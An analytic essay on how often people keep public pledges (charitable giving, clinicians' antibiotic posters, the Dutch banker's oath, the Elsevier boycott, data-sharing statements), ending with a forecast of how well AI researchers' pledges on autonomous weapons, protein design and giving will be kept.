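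Those two replies matter because the follow-up respondents are used to represent thousands of people. The table shows how the estimated share of all pledgers who gave to highly effective charities in 2023 depends on assumptions about silent pledgers who didn't answer the first survey. The estimates assume that everyone who logged a donation really made one.

| Assumption about silent pledgers who didn't answer | Share of all pledgers who gave in 2023 |
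|---|---|
| None of them gave | 39% |
| A quarter gave, as in the follow-up if both vague replies count | 53% |
| 58% gave, as in the first survey | 73% |

Whitfield uses the first assumption to estimate that about 40% of pledgers give to highly effective charities in a given year. He then writes that 40% may not be giving to them, but his arithmetic implies about 60%.

The bottom row is the least credible, because people who had stopped giving had an obvious reason to ignore a survey about it. The top row is probably a little too low, because some people miss emails or never answer surveys, and Whitfield doesn't believe that every silent pledger who didn't reply had given nothing. A figure between 40% and 50% seems most likely, though eight replies are too few to rule out a higher one. The true figure could also be below the lowest figure in the table if many of the recurring donations on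 record had stopped.

All of these percentages count people who gave any amount to a qualifying charity, so the share who gave a full 10% must be lower. Some people who reported giving nothing may have donated to a local hospital or food bank, which the survey question would have excluded.

A year without a donation also doesn't mean that someone has abandoned the pledge. Most respondents to the follow-up survey said they intended to give in future or that they'd had no income in 2023. A pledger with no income who gives nothing hasn't obviously broken a promise to give a tenth of what she earns. But Whitfield points out that people who still meant to keep their pledge were probably more willing to reply, so some who didn't reply may have given it up. That would make pledge-keeping look more common than it was, as denials did for virginity pledges.

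### What pledgers would have given anyway

Whitfield estimates that 33% of the money pledgers give would not have been donated without Giving What We Can.

The estimate starts from surveys in which pledgers said how much of their giving the organization had caused. Someone who gives $10,000 and believes she would otherwise have given $6,000 attributes 40% to the organization. In one survey, the largest donors among ordinary pledgers credited it with 41% of their giving, while smaller donors generally credited it with 60% or more. Whitfield separately surveyed about 30 of the very largest pledge donors. He found no evidence that the organization had influenced those who gave more than $1 million a year, so he left them out of the estimate. From the others' answers, he estimated that it had caused 14% of their giving.

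He then assumed that the organization had influenced people who didn't answer half as much as it had influenced those who did. The large donors who credited it with 41% accounted for 61% of their group's donations, so his estimate for the whole group is 0.61 × 41% + 0.39 × 20.5%, or 33%. Repeating this for other groups and surveys gave 37% for ordinary pledgers. Combining that with 14% for major donors, who gave about a fifth of the money, produced the overall figure of 33%. Whitfield admits that he has no strong reason for choosing half. His more cautious estimate, 26%, assumes a quarter.

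Pledgers' answers are a bigger weakness than the adjustment. A pledger who says she would have given $6,000 without the pledge is guessing, and nobody can check her guess. Without it, she might have met other donors or joined a different organization. She may understate the figure to be kind to the organization that is asking, or overstate it because she prefers to believe that her generosity is her own. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

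The surveys also asked about the organization, which recommends charities, runs a donation website and keeps in touch with members as well as collecting pledges. About 15% of the pledgers who said it had influenced their giving didn't name the pledge as a reason. The 33% is therefore an estimate of what the whole organization adds, and the effect of the pledge alone is presumably smaller.

Smaller donors said that the organization had made more difference to them, which fits better evidence from the vote-pledge trials, where the estimated effect was largest among young people who had never voted. But Whitfield's estimate, unlike those trials, has no comparison group. Even a matched comparison would help, if it followed donors who had similar incomes and had given similar amounts before some of them pledged.

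The estimated value of a new pledge depends heavily on what share of the donations is assumed to be extra. Whitfield starts with lifetime donations of $100,000 and reduces them to $61,000 by discounting gifts by 3.5% for each year of delay. About 77% of that, or $47,000, goes to charities he counts as highly effective, and a third of the $47,000 is about $15,000. A pledge would be worth $4,700 in extra donations if the true share were 10% and about $24,000 if it were 50%, and the surveys aren't strong enough to exclude either.

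Whitfield was evaluating his own employer, which uses these figures to raise money. That is a reason for caution about the 33%, which depends on several judgment calls. It matters less for the retention findings, because they made the organization look worse and cut the estimated value of a pledge by about a third.

### Billionaires who promise half

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, asks billionaires to promise most of their wealth to charity. It has no legal force. Signatories can keep it during their lives or through their wills, so a living billionaire who has so far given nothing hasn't broken it. Researchers can check whether someone kept a yearly pledge within twelve months, but they may have to wait forty years to check this one.

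The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank, tried to measure how many signatories had kept their pledge in its 2025 report *The Giving Pledge at 15*. It judged that eight of the 22 signatories who had died (36%) had given away at least half of their wealth. Among the living Americans who had signed in 2010, it judged that only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had done so. The figure for signatories who had died is more informative because their pledges had come due, but it is uncertain because estates can take years to settle and families don't have to publish what they give.

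Slow giving may not reduce a large fortune. If investments worth $10 billion grow by 7% a year, they earn $700 million in the first year, so an owner who donates $300 million a year still grows richer. To keep the pledge, she will have to give much faster later or leave the money to charity in her will.

Most of the signatories' donations have gone to foundations, many of which they or their families control. The think tank estimated that the original American signatories had donated $206 billion, about $164 billion (80%) of it to private foundations. These gifts count toward the pledge as soon as the foundation receives them, but American law generally requires such foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, so working charities may wait a long time for the money. Counting the gifts in full is reasonable when measuring whether billionaires keep their word, but it overstates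 how much charities have received.

Some Giving Pledge signers already planned to give before it began in 2010, which is a clear example of selection. Buffett announced in 2006 that he would give away most of his fortune, and the Gates family had been running a large foundation for a decade when the pledge started. Their donations would raise the share of pledges counted as kept, but the pledge can't have caused plans that came before it. It may still have influenced other billionaires.

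Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to make a legally binding commitment to donate a share of what they personally earn from selling their company. A founder signs before she has the money and owes it when the sale goes through, so she is less free than an ordinary pledger to stop giving. Many companies never sell for much, so many of these pledges will never come due, and dividing the money donated so far by the total pledged would make founders look far less reliable than they are. An accurate measure of how well founders keep their pledges would include only those who have sold their companies and compare what each one donated with what she owed.

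## Promises by doctors, bankers and scientists about their own work

Giving pledges are hard to check because donors can give without telling anyone. Professional work usually leaves better records. A clinic's files show who prescribed antibiotics, and a journal prints its authors' names. If pledges work only when other people are watching, as one view holds, these promises should work well, because patients, colleagues and customers are often present when professionals have to keep them. But professionals also have to keep such promises many times, sometimes under pressure from a patient or a sales target to break them.

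### Posters in the examination room

Antibiotics don't work on viruses, which cause most colds and sore throats, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Knight and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a public promise would reduce this unnecessary prescribing at five community clinics in Los Angeles. Of the 15 clinicians invited, 14 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly chose seven to each sign a poster-sized letter with their photograph and a promise to avoid antibiotics likely to do more harm than good. The letters hung in their examination rooms for 12 weeks from February 2012, while the other seven clinicians had no poster.

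The researchers used the records of 954 adult patients. While the posters were up, the clinicians who had signed them prescribed antibiotics in 33.7% of the visits where guidelines advise against it, down from 43.5% before. The other clinicians' rate rose from 42.8% to 52.7%. Subtracting one change from the other gives a reduction of 19.7 percentage points, with an interval from 5.8 to 33.0.

That is several times the effect of the vote pledges, and half of it comes from the rise among clinicians without posters. The posters went up during peak cold and flu season, so some rise was plausible. But the unadjusted rates had also changed considerably before any clinician made a pledge.

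| Share of visits with an inappropriate prescription | 6–10 months before | 3–6 months before | 0–3 months before | Posters up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without posters | 46.2% | 44.9% | 37.3% | 48.8% |
| Clinicians with posters | 46.4% | 50.6% | 40.4% | 36.0% |

The poster group's prescribing rate had already fallen by ten points in the months before the posters appeared. But the gap between the groups had never changed by more than six points from one period to the next, and it changed by 16 when the posters went up, so they probably had some effect. The size of that effect is very uncertain, because each clinician had only about 16 relevant visits during the 12 weeks. If one of the group's seven clinicians had gone from prescribing in 80% of those visits to 20%, that change alone would have lowered the group's rate by more than eight points.

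Clinicians could have appeared to keep the promise by recording a diagnosis that justifies antibiotics, such as pneumonia. Meeker and colleagues found no sign of this but had too few visits to rule it out. They also acknowledge that patients could read the posters and may have stopped asking for antibiotics, so some of the effect may have come from informing patients rather than from the clinicians' commitment. Earlier trials of posters without a personal promise had weak or negative results, which suggests that information alone wasn't enough.

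Nobody measured prescribing after the posters came down. The effect didn't fade during the 12 weeks, but the posters, with the clinicians' photographs and signatures, stayed on the walls of the rooms where they worked throughout. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of making the promise from the effect of being reminded of it daily. *Antimicrobial stewardship in the primary care setting* adds that the clinics had volunteered and were highly motivated, so the posters might have less effect at ordinary clinics.

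### Nearly 900 prescribers in England

A much larger trial found no effect. *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice* (Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 196 practices or small groups of practices to one of three conditions. Sixty carried on as usual, 66 got commitment posters, and 70 got posters and a recorded phone message telling callers that the practice didn't prescribe antibiotics for colds and flu. The trial ran for six months in 2016, and 889 prescribers signed up for posters.

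Before the trial, practices averaged 463 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients. Practices with posters alone prescribed 5.7 more items per 1,000 patients than control practices, with an interval from 9.8 fewer to 21.1 more. Practices with both posters and the phone message prescribed 12.6 fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a secondary analysis that separated the two interventions, the message seemed to cut prescribing by 18.4 items per 1,000 patients, while the posters again showed no effect.

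The English records don't include the reason for each prescription, so the researchers had to count all antibiotics, including necessary ones. That would dilute any effect, but probably not enough to hide one as large as in Los Angeles. Sallis and colleagues cite estimates that 46% of antibiotics are for respiratory infections and that as many as half of those may be unnecessary, which comes to about 106 items per 1,000 patients. The Los Angeles posters cut unnecessary prescribing to about 37% below what it would otherwise have been. The researchers could confirm that 312 of the 555 doctors in the poster-only practices had a poster up. Multiplying these figures gives an expected drop of about 22 items, well outside the interval. If only a quarter of the respiratory prescriptions were unnecessary, the expected drop would be 11, still just outside it.

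One explanation is that many of the English doctors hadn't really promised anything. The researchers asked for a photograph and a handwritten name but not a signature, which they worried someone might misuse. They also couldn't be sure that the doctors had read the poster, since someone else at the practice may have sent in the details. Supporters of the commitment and consistency hypothesis would expect such a passive commitment to do little. English appointments are also shorter, typically 10 minutes compared with 20 in the United States, which leaves less time to explain to a coughing patient why she isn't getting a prescription.

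Chance and publication bias are at least as good an explanation, since the Los Angeles trial had only 14 clinicians. But some independent evidence suggests that doctors don't always feel committed by a poster. Researchers displayed a similar charter in waiting rooms in France, and *French general practitioners’ and patients’ acceptability of a public commitment charter* reports that few of the doctors felt it committed them publicly.

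### Promises to avoid wasteful care

Jeffrey Kullgren, who teaches medicine at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues have run two trials of promises to follow the recommendations of Choosing Wisely, a campaign against medical care that does patients little good. In both trials, every clinic started without the promises and introduced them at a randomly chosen time, so the researchers could compare each clinic before and after the change.

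In the first trial, published in 2018, researchers invited 45 clinicians at six clinics to sign a private letter promising not to order scans for simple back pain or headaches, or unnecessary antibiotics for sinus infections. For one to six months, those who signed got reminders during patients' visits, weekly emails, and handouts to give to patients. The share of visits with a wasteful order didn't change overall. It fell by 1.2 percentage points for back pain, but orders for possible substitutes, such as referrals to specialists, rose by 1.9 points, so clinicians may have replaced some unnecessary care with other unnecessary care. None of the changes lasted into the three months after the reminders stopped.

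The second trial was more public and had better results. According to Healio's *Choosing Wisely intervention decreases low-value care for older patients* (2024), it covered 81 clinicians and 8,030 older patients at eight clinics. The clinicians promised in writing to avoid unnecessarily aggressive drug treatment for diabetes, sedatives as the first choice for insomnia or anxiety, and routine blood tests for prostate cancer. The clinics displayed the clinicians' photographs in public areas and examination rooms, and the researchers emailed the clinicians each week with alternatives to the care they had promised to avoid. Patients received wasteful care in 20.5% of months before the promises and 16.0% afterward. After adjustment, the odds of such care were 21% lower, equivalent to a drop from 20.5% to about 17%, with an interval of roughly 14% to 20%.

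The contrast between private letters and public photographs is only weak evidence that pledges work only when other people can see them, because the second trial also covered different treatments, suggested alternatives and mailed information to patients before their appointments.

After making the promise, the clinicians became more likely to reduce or stop diabetes drugs, but not sedatives. Kullgren and his colleagues suggest that it is harder to withhold treatment from patients who have symptoms. A patient whose blood sugar is a little high may not notice a smaller dose, but someone who can't sleep will notice losing her pills and may complain.

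Breaches of doctors' posted promises are also harder to detect than they might seem. A patient can see the promise and her prescription, but she usually can't judge whether the prescription was necessary. Another doctor could judge that, but is rarely in the room.

### The Dutch banker's oath

The Netherlands was the first country to require an ethics oath from everyone who works in a bank. Loonen and Rutgers trace the idea to the Dutch debate over how to restore confidence in the financial sector after the 2008 crisis. Senior executives have had to take the oath since 2013 and all bank employees since 2015. They promise, among other things, to put customers' interests first and to obey the rules that apply to them. Those who break the oath can face disciplinary proceedings.

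Because the oath is compulsory for Dutch bankers, researchers don't have to worry that more honest bankers chose to take it. But they also have no comparison group of similar Dutch bankers who haven't sworn it.

DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports that, according to Dutch researchers, two-thirds of the financial staff who took the oath didn't feel bound by it. Cialdini would expect this of a promise required by law. But people's behavior may not match how bound they feel, so it is more useful to look at what bankers do.

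Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained people posing as customers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each customer wanted to buy an €8,000 car, had €12,000 in savings and asked whether to take out a loan. A Dutch budgeting institute recommends that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could have paid in cash. The loan would have cost more and mainly benefited the bank.

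Of the advisers whose customer didn't mention the oath, 46.3% favored the loan, compared with 29.9% of those whose customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, didn't reduce the share who favored the loan. The researchers registered the study in advance, but each group had only about 67 advisers, so the interval for the 16.4-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 33 points.

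All of these advisers had already sworn the oath, so the experiment measures the effect of mentioning it, not of swearing it. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) point out in *Why do oaths work?* that a customer who asks about the oath may also seem more likely to file a complaint. The advisers may have been thinking about their promise or about the disciplinary board. Nearly half of them steered an ordinary customer toward a loan he didn't need, even though they had promised to put customers first. Swearing the oath may have improved their advice somewhat, but a reminder could clearly still improve it further.

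Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 people living in the Netherlands, and almost half either didn't know that bankers swear an oath or thought it unlikely that they do. That matters if bankers care what their customers think of them. In a laboratory game about financial advice, the same researchers found that about 10% of advisers were always truthful without an oath, 40% when they had sworn one that investors didn't know about, and 75% when investors knew. These percentages won't carry over to real bankers, who swore their oath years ago rather than minutes before giving advice. But telling customers about the oath might do more good than improving the ceremony.

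The evidence is better for a related promise by Dutch accountants. Kingsuwankul and colleagues describe a study by Heese and others (2023) that compared companies whose finance chiefs had to take a new integrity pledge with companies whose chiefs did not. The companies with the pledge reduced their discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment and that managers can use to make results look better. The rule covered people with a professional accounting degree, so the finance chiefs didn't choose whether to pledge. But anything else that changed for professional accountants at the same time could have contributed to the difference.

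### The boycott of Elsevier

Scientists have promised to give up more. In 2012, after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, researchers began signing the Cost of Knowledge, a public statement that criticizes the publisher Elsevier for its high prices and for selling journals in large bundles that include titles libraries don't want. Signers could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to referee for them and not to do editorial work for them. The campaign counts as a public pledge, though it is often called a petition, because its signers promised to change their own behavior.

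By 2016, almost 16,000 people had signed the Cost of Knowledge boycott of Elsevier, and more than 80% of them had promised not to publish with the company. *On the Cost of Knowledge* (Heyman, Moors and Storms, 2016) checked whether they had kept that promise. Looking up publications took a long time, so the study covered only chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signers in each. The researchers searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources for everything these people had published since signing.

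Of the signers sampled, 21% couldn't be identified and 19% seemed to have published nothing. Another 23% had published with Elsevier, and the remaining 37% had published only elsewhere. So within about four years, 38% of the signers known to have published anything (23% out of 60%) had broken their promise not to publish with Elsevier.

Heyman and colleagues think this figure overstates how many signers broke the pledge in some ways. Co-authors don't always choose the journal, and signers were neither first nor last author 65% of the time in chemistry and 46% in psychology. A few had said when they signed that the choice might not be theirs. Others may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal, or may have thought that an open-access article didn't violate the spirit of the boycott. The figure also understates violations in some ways. It leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected,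 and where the dates were unclear, Heyman and colleagues gave signers the benefit of the doubt.

The figure also depends on how much people publish. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being published by Elsevier. A psychologist who publishes three papers then has a 27% chance of breaking the promise at least once, while a chemist who publishes ten has a 65% chance, even though both avoid Elsevier equally well. This could help explain why 29% of the chemists in the sample had published with Elsevier but only 17% of the psychologists. A better measure would be the share of each signer's papers that Elsevier published.

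The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the promise changed anything. Researchers could learn more by comparing signers' publications before and after 2012 with those of colleagues in the same departments. Another useful comparison would be with signers who promised only to stop refereeing or editing, because they shared the complaint about Elsevier but didn't promise to publish elsewhere. Some of them, though, may have left out that promise because they expected to need Elsevier's journals.

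Keeping the promise could hurt a signer who needed a publication in a prestigious journal to get a job, or whose co-authors did. Heyman and colleagues compare the boycott to a social dilemma, because each signer does best if everyone else boycotts Elsevier while she keeps publishing there.

Anyone could in principle have spotted a breach, because the list of signers and their publications are both public. But checking 1,000 people was a research project, and a signer could reasonably assume that nobody would bother.

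Heyman and colleagues checked only the promise about publishing. Most journals keep their referees' names secret, so an outsider can't tell whether a signer has kept reviewing for Elsevier. Editorial work would be easier to check, since journals usually list their editors, but someone would have to compare old and current lists.

Heyman and colleagues credit the Elsevier boycott with several editors' resignations, including those of the entire board of the linguistics journal *Lingua*, who founded the open-access journal *Glossa*. These editors may have had enough grievances to leave without a boycott. Resigning together is also easier in some ways than never publishing with Elsevier again, because the editors had to act only once and nobody had to give up a position while colleagues kept theirs.

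### Refusing missile-defense money

Scientists' pledges to refuse military work raise the same problems. In the mid-1980s, thousands of American scientists and engineers pledged not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. The signatures are good evidence of opposition to the program, but not of how many people turned down money they would otherwise have taken. A laser researcher might have had to give up a large grant to keep the pledge, while a physicist who studied distant galaxies could keep it without changing anything about their work.

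A matched comparison would need records of military funding from before and after the pledge, including grants that reached signers through a subcontract or a colleague's laboratory. Even if the pledge greatly changed what individual signers did, it might not slow the program, because the money they turned down could go to someone else.

### Data available on request

Scientists also make small promises in their own papers. Many journals require authors to state whether other people can have their data, and a common answer is that the data are available on reasonable request. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) examined 3,556 articles that BioMed Central published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had indicated that they would share their data, and the researchers contacted those authors to ask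 for it.

According to a summary, *Scientific “Data Sharing” in the Real World*, 254 authors (14%) replied to requests for their data, and 1,670 (93%) either didn't reply or declined. That leaves 122 (about 7%) who shared. About 86% of those asked didn't reply, and roughly half of those who did reply sent their data. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) likewise reports that only around 7% provided usable data.

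Some authors must have had innocent reasons for not replying. Scientists change jobs and lose access to old email accounts, and an author might not consider a request from people studying data sharing reasonable. But even if half of the authors who didn't reply never saw the request, only 12% of those who did see it shared their data.

This is one of the lowest rates of promise-keeping discussed so far, though the rate for the blood-donation pledges in Bonn was lower. Making the promise takes no effort, and the journal won't publish the article without a statement of some kind. Keeping it can take days, because the author has to find the files, label them so that a stranger can use them and remove anything that identifies patients. She also risks someone finding a mistake. If she ignores a request for the files, only the person who sent it will know, unless they complain to the journal.

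The researchers didn't send the same request to authors who had promised nothing, so we can't tell whether the statements made anyone more willing to share.

Some authors had put their data online before publication, so they didn't need to promise to share it. Library Learning Space (2022), which carries *Nature*'s report on the study, puts their number at 381, about three times the 122 who shared on request. They may have been more willing to share to begin with, or their fields may have expected it. But an author who has already posted her data can't later decide she is too busy to send it, and a journal that wants readers to have the data can ask for it before agreeing to publish the paper.

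## What the evidence predicts for AI researchers' pledges

Many of the best-known statements that AI researchers have signed recently call on others to act. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. A 2025 statement, covered in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, calls for a ban on AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. An engineer could sign either one and keep doing the same job without breaking her word. Research on people who promise to change their own behavior is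 therefore only weak evidence about what these signatories will do.

Companies' pledges differ from researchers' own pledges. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, removed its commitment to pause development, but this did not mean that any of its researchers had broken a personal promise.

Some pledges commit their signers to abstain from certain work, follow a practice or give money away. There seem to be no controlled studies of these pledges, so every prediction here is an inference from studies of other people.

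### Abstaining, following a practice and giving

The best-known promise to abstain is the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. Signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge, 2,400 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind. It now has 5,218 signatures. The pledge has no end date and describes no way of checking whether people keep it.

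In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins made commitments that mostly concern how they work. They pledged to use AI "to the benefit of society" and to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. More than 170 research team leaders have signed. The commitments also include more specific duties, such as reporting concerning research practices and buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for biosecurity risks, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. A newsletter item, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, praised the commitments but said they contained many general principles and relatively few concrete actions.

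In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that all of the company's founders have "pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". He adds that employees have individually pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has committed to matching. He presents these donations as a response to the inequality that AI may cause, so the pledges are about a risk from AI but don't restrict anyone's work on it.

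His sentence about the founders leaves out when they will give and when to measure their wealth. Suppose a founder has $10 billion now and will have $20 billion in ten years. Her 80% pledge would require $8 billion if it applies to her present wealth, but $16 billion if it applies to her wealth in ten years.

### What some well-known signatories did next

Nobody seems to have tracked the signatories of the weapons pledge as a group, but some information is public about a few famous ones. In February 2025, Google removed a ban on weapons work from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but that some countries were building them anyway. In April 2026, news outlets reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified settings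 for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes language against using the AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he argues that signatories who kept building Google's AI after the deal were in effect supporting autonomous weapons. He names Hassabis, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He thinks such signatories should explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit they no longer hold it, or quit.

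A defender could reply that building a general-purpose model isn't the same as supporting a weapon someone else might make with it. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* cautions that reporting hasn't established that Google's models independently select targets. Turner gives one participant's account, and he acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

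Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company. In a note added to the essay, Turner credits him with honoring the pledge but acknowledges that nothing public suggests he left because of the Pentagon deal. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that on the same day Google told employees Hassabis would give up the chief executive's job and become chairman. Researchers relying only on employment records might count Dean as breaking the pledge in July and keeping it in August, even if his views on weapons hadn't changed.

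Musk's case is just as hard to classify. His companies SpaceX and xAI entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Later phases include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Whether taking part breaks the pledge depends on whether a person would approve each attack. Google also entered what appears to be the same contest. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records that Turner cites from Bloomberg, though its official reason was a lack of resources.

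We can't estimate from these cases how often signatories keep their pledges. The cases became news because the signatories are famous and their companies work with the Pentagon. Thousands of other signatories may never have had to make such a decision.

Some employees who are not known to have signed the pledge also quit over the Pentagon deal. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch left in October 2026, a few months after Turner. If they never signed, they refused such work without a pledge, and even if they did sign, they might have left anyway.

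Experts met in January 2025 to build on the protein designers' commitments. The abstract of their report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, describes recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders but doesn't mention any check on whether the designers had kept those commitments.

### Comparing them with the studied pledges

The table compares these pledges with four that researchers have studied. The judgments about temptation and visibility are rough.

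| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | Temptation to break it | Visibility of a breach | Clarity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | An hour or so | Weak | Official records show who voted | High | One election |
| Virginity | High for many people | Strong and frequent | Low | Fairly high | Until marriage |
| Giving 10% of income | Thousands of dollars a year | Recurs every year | Low | High on the amount | Life |
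| Boycotting Elsevier | Sometimes a good publication | Recurs with each paper | High, but few people check | High | No end date |
| Refusing autonomous-weapons work | Nothing for most, a job for some | Rare but sometimes strong | Low when work is classified | Low on what counts as support | No end date |
| Protein-design commitments | Low for buying DNA, higher for reporting a colleague | Varies by duty | Suppliers have records of orders, but unreported concerns stay hidden | High for buying DNA, low for avoiding harm | No end date |
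| Anthropic founders' giving | Most of a fortune | Grows with the fortune | Fairly high for large gifts | High on the share, low on timing | No deadline |

The Elsevier boycott is the closest match to the weapons pledge, because it also asked scientists to refuse something at work. But almost every active scientist has to choose a journal, and an author's publication record is public. An AI researcher may never get an offer to work on weapons, and if she accepts one, the work may be secret.

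Most of the protein designers will probably buy DNA from screened suppliers, especially if they did so before signing. Most signers would then keep the pledge, but it would have little effect on their behavior. Reporting a colleague is harder, and nobody else may know that a scientist had a concern and kept quiet, so signers will probably keep that promise much less often. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom DailyAI quotes, suggested regulating the machines that make proteins instead of the AI research. Such a rule wouldn't depend on each researcher keeping a promise.

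The founders' pledge is more like the billionaires' Giving Pledge than the 10% Pledge, because nothing falls due each year. It will probably cause only part of their eventual giving. Daniela Amodei, another founder, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy was already part of how the founders thought the company should be run. The founders could make the pledge much easier to check by publishing a schedule, and much harder to break by transferring shares to a charity now.

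### A forecast for 1,000 signatories

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers publicly pledge never to work on weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval, and someone checks what they have done five years later. The forecast depends on three numbers:

- T is the share who face temptation, meaning that they have the chance to do such work and a real reason to take it.
- C is the share of tempted signatories who comply by refusing.
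- B is the share of tempted signatories who would have refused without the pledge.

People who never face temptation keep the pledge automatically, so:

Keeping rate = 1 − T(1 − C)

Pledge effect = T(C − B)

As a central guess, let T be 10%, C be 70% and B be 65%. Of the 1,000 signatories, 100 face temptation. Of those, 70 refuse and 30 accept, so 97% of signatories keep the pledge. But 65 of the 70 would have refused without it. The pledge therefore leads to only five extra refusals, raising the share of signatories who stay away from the work by half a percentage point, from 96.5% to 97%.

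These inputs are assumptions. No good survey measures how many AI researchers get the chance to work on weapons, so T could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. The central value of C is somewhat higher than 62%, the share of publishing signers who had avoided Elsevier after about four years, partly because some of those who broke that promise may have done so unknowingly. The range for C, 50% to 85%, allows for researchers who are much less or much more determined.

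B is the hardest to estimate. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. In April 2026, about 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees signed a petition against classified work, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Both figures cover all staff, whereas people who sign a pledge are already more opposed to such work. Signing a letter is also easier than turning down a job, though some people refuse work quietly and never sign anything. A range of 40% to 80% seems reasonable.

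The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values. A negative number in the last column means the pledge backfired.

| Assumption changed | Range | Keeping rate | Extra refusals per 1,000 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.0% | 5 |
| Share tempted (T) | 2% to 30% | 99.4% to 91.0% | 1 to 15 |
| Share of those who comply (C) | 50% to 85% | 95.0% to 98.5% | −15 to 20 |
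| Share who would have refused anyway (B) | 40% to 80% | 97.0% | 30 to −10 |

The keeping rate depends most on the share of people who are tempted. The pledge's effect depends most on the share who would have refused anyway, which doesn't change the keeping rate. An organization could therefore track all 1,000 people perfectly, report that 97% kept their word, and still not know whether the pledge prevented 30 people from doing the work or led ten more to do it.

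The extremes in the last two rows are unlikely, because C and B tend to rise and fall together. Very determined researchers would mostly refuse with or without a pledge. The better studies of other pledges suggest a gap between C and B of zero to about 15 percentage points. That implies zero to 15 extra refusals if 10% of signatories are tempted, and zero to 45 if 30% are.

The forecast would be very different for a pledge that applied to most signatories' daily work. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition states that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If 1,000 of their employees instead promised not to help automate it, perhaps 80% would face temptation. With C and B unchanged, the keeping rate would fall to 76%, but the pledge would have a larger effect, because the number of extra refusals would rise to 40.

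Even then, as with the missile-defense pledge, someone else might do the work that signatories refuse.

### How the promises are likely to fail

Many long-term givers stop early, and recorded giving falls fastest in the first few years. The weapons pledge should fail differently, because signatories can keep it at first by doing nothing. Failures are more likely to cluster in a few months when a large employer takes on military work and many signatories have to decide at once. If temptation were instead spread evenly over the five years, about 20 of the 1,000 signatories would face it in the first year and six would give in. The protein designers are at greater risk of lapsing early because they have to change their routines. Perhaps 30–50% of the research teams that need to make a change won't have made it after a year, a guess based loosely on the 41% of givers who record no giving in their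 first year.

AI researchers will probably forget their pledges less often than the virginity pledgers, most of whom denied five years later that they had ever pledged. The researchers sign as adults, and colleagues can look up their names. If an interviewer asked signatories five years later whether they had signed, without showing them the list, perhaps 10–30% would say no or be unsure.

Reinterpretation is a bigger risk, because "support" can mean anything from designing a weapon to improving a model that the military also buys. Most of the 30 signatories who accept the work in the central forecast would probably say they hadn't broken the pledge, and some would be right, because the wording is unclear. Dissonance theory predicts that people will choose whichever reading lets them keep both their job and their good opinion of themselves. It would help to ask signatories, before any of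 them has a reason to prefer one answer, which jobs the pledge rules out.

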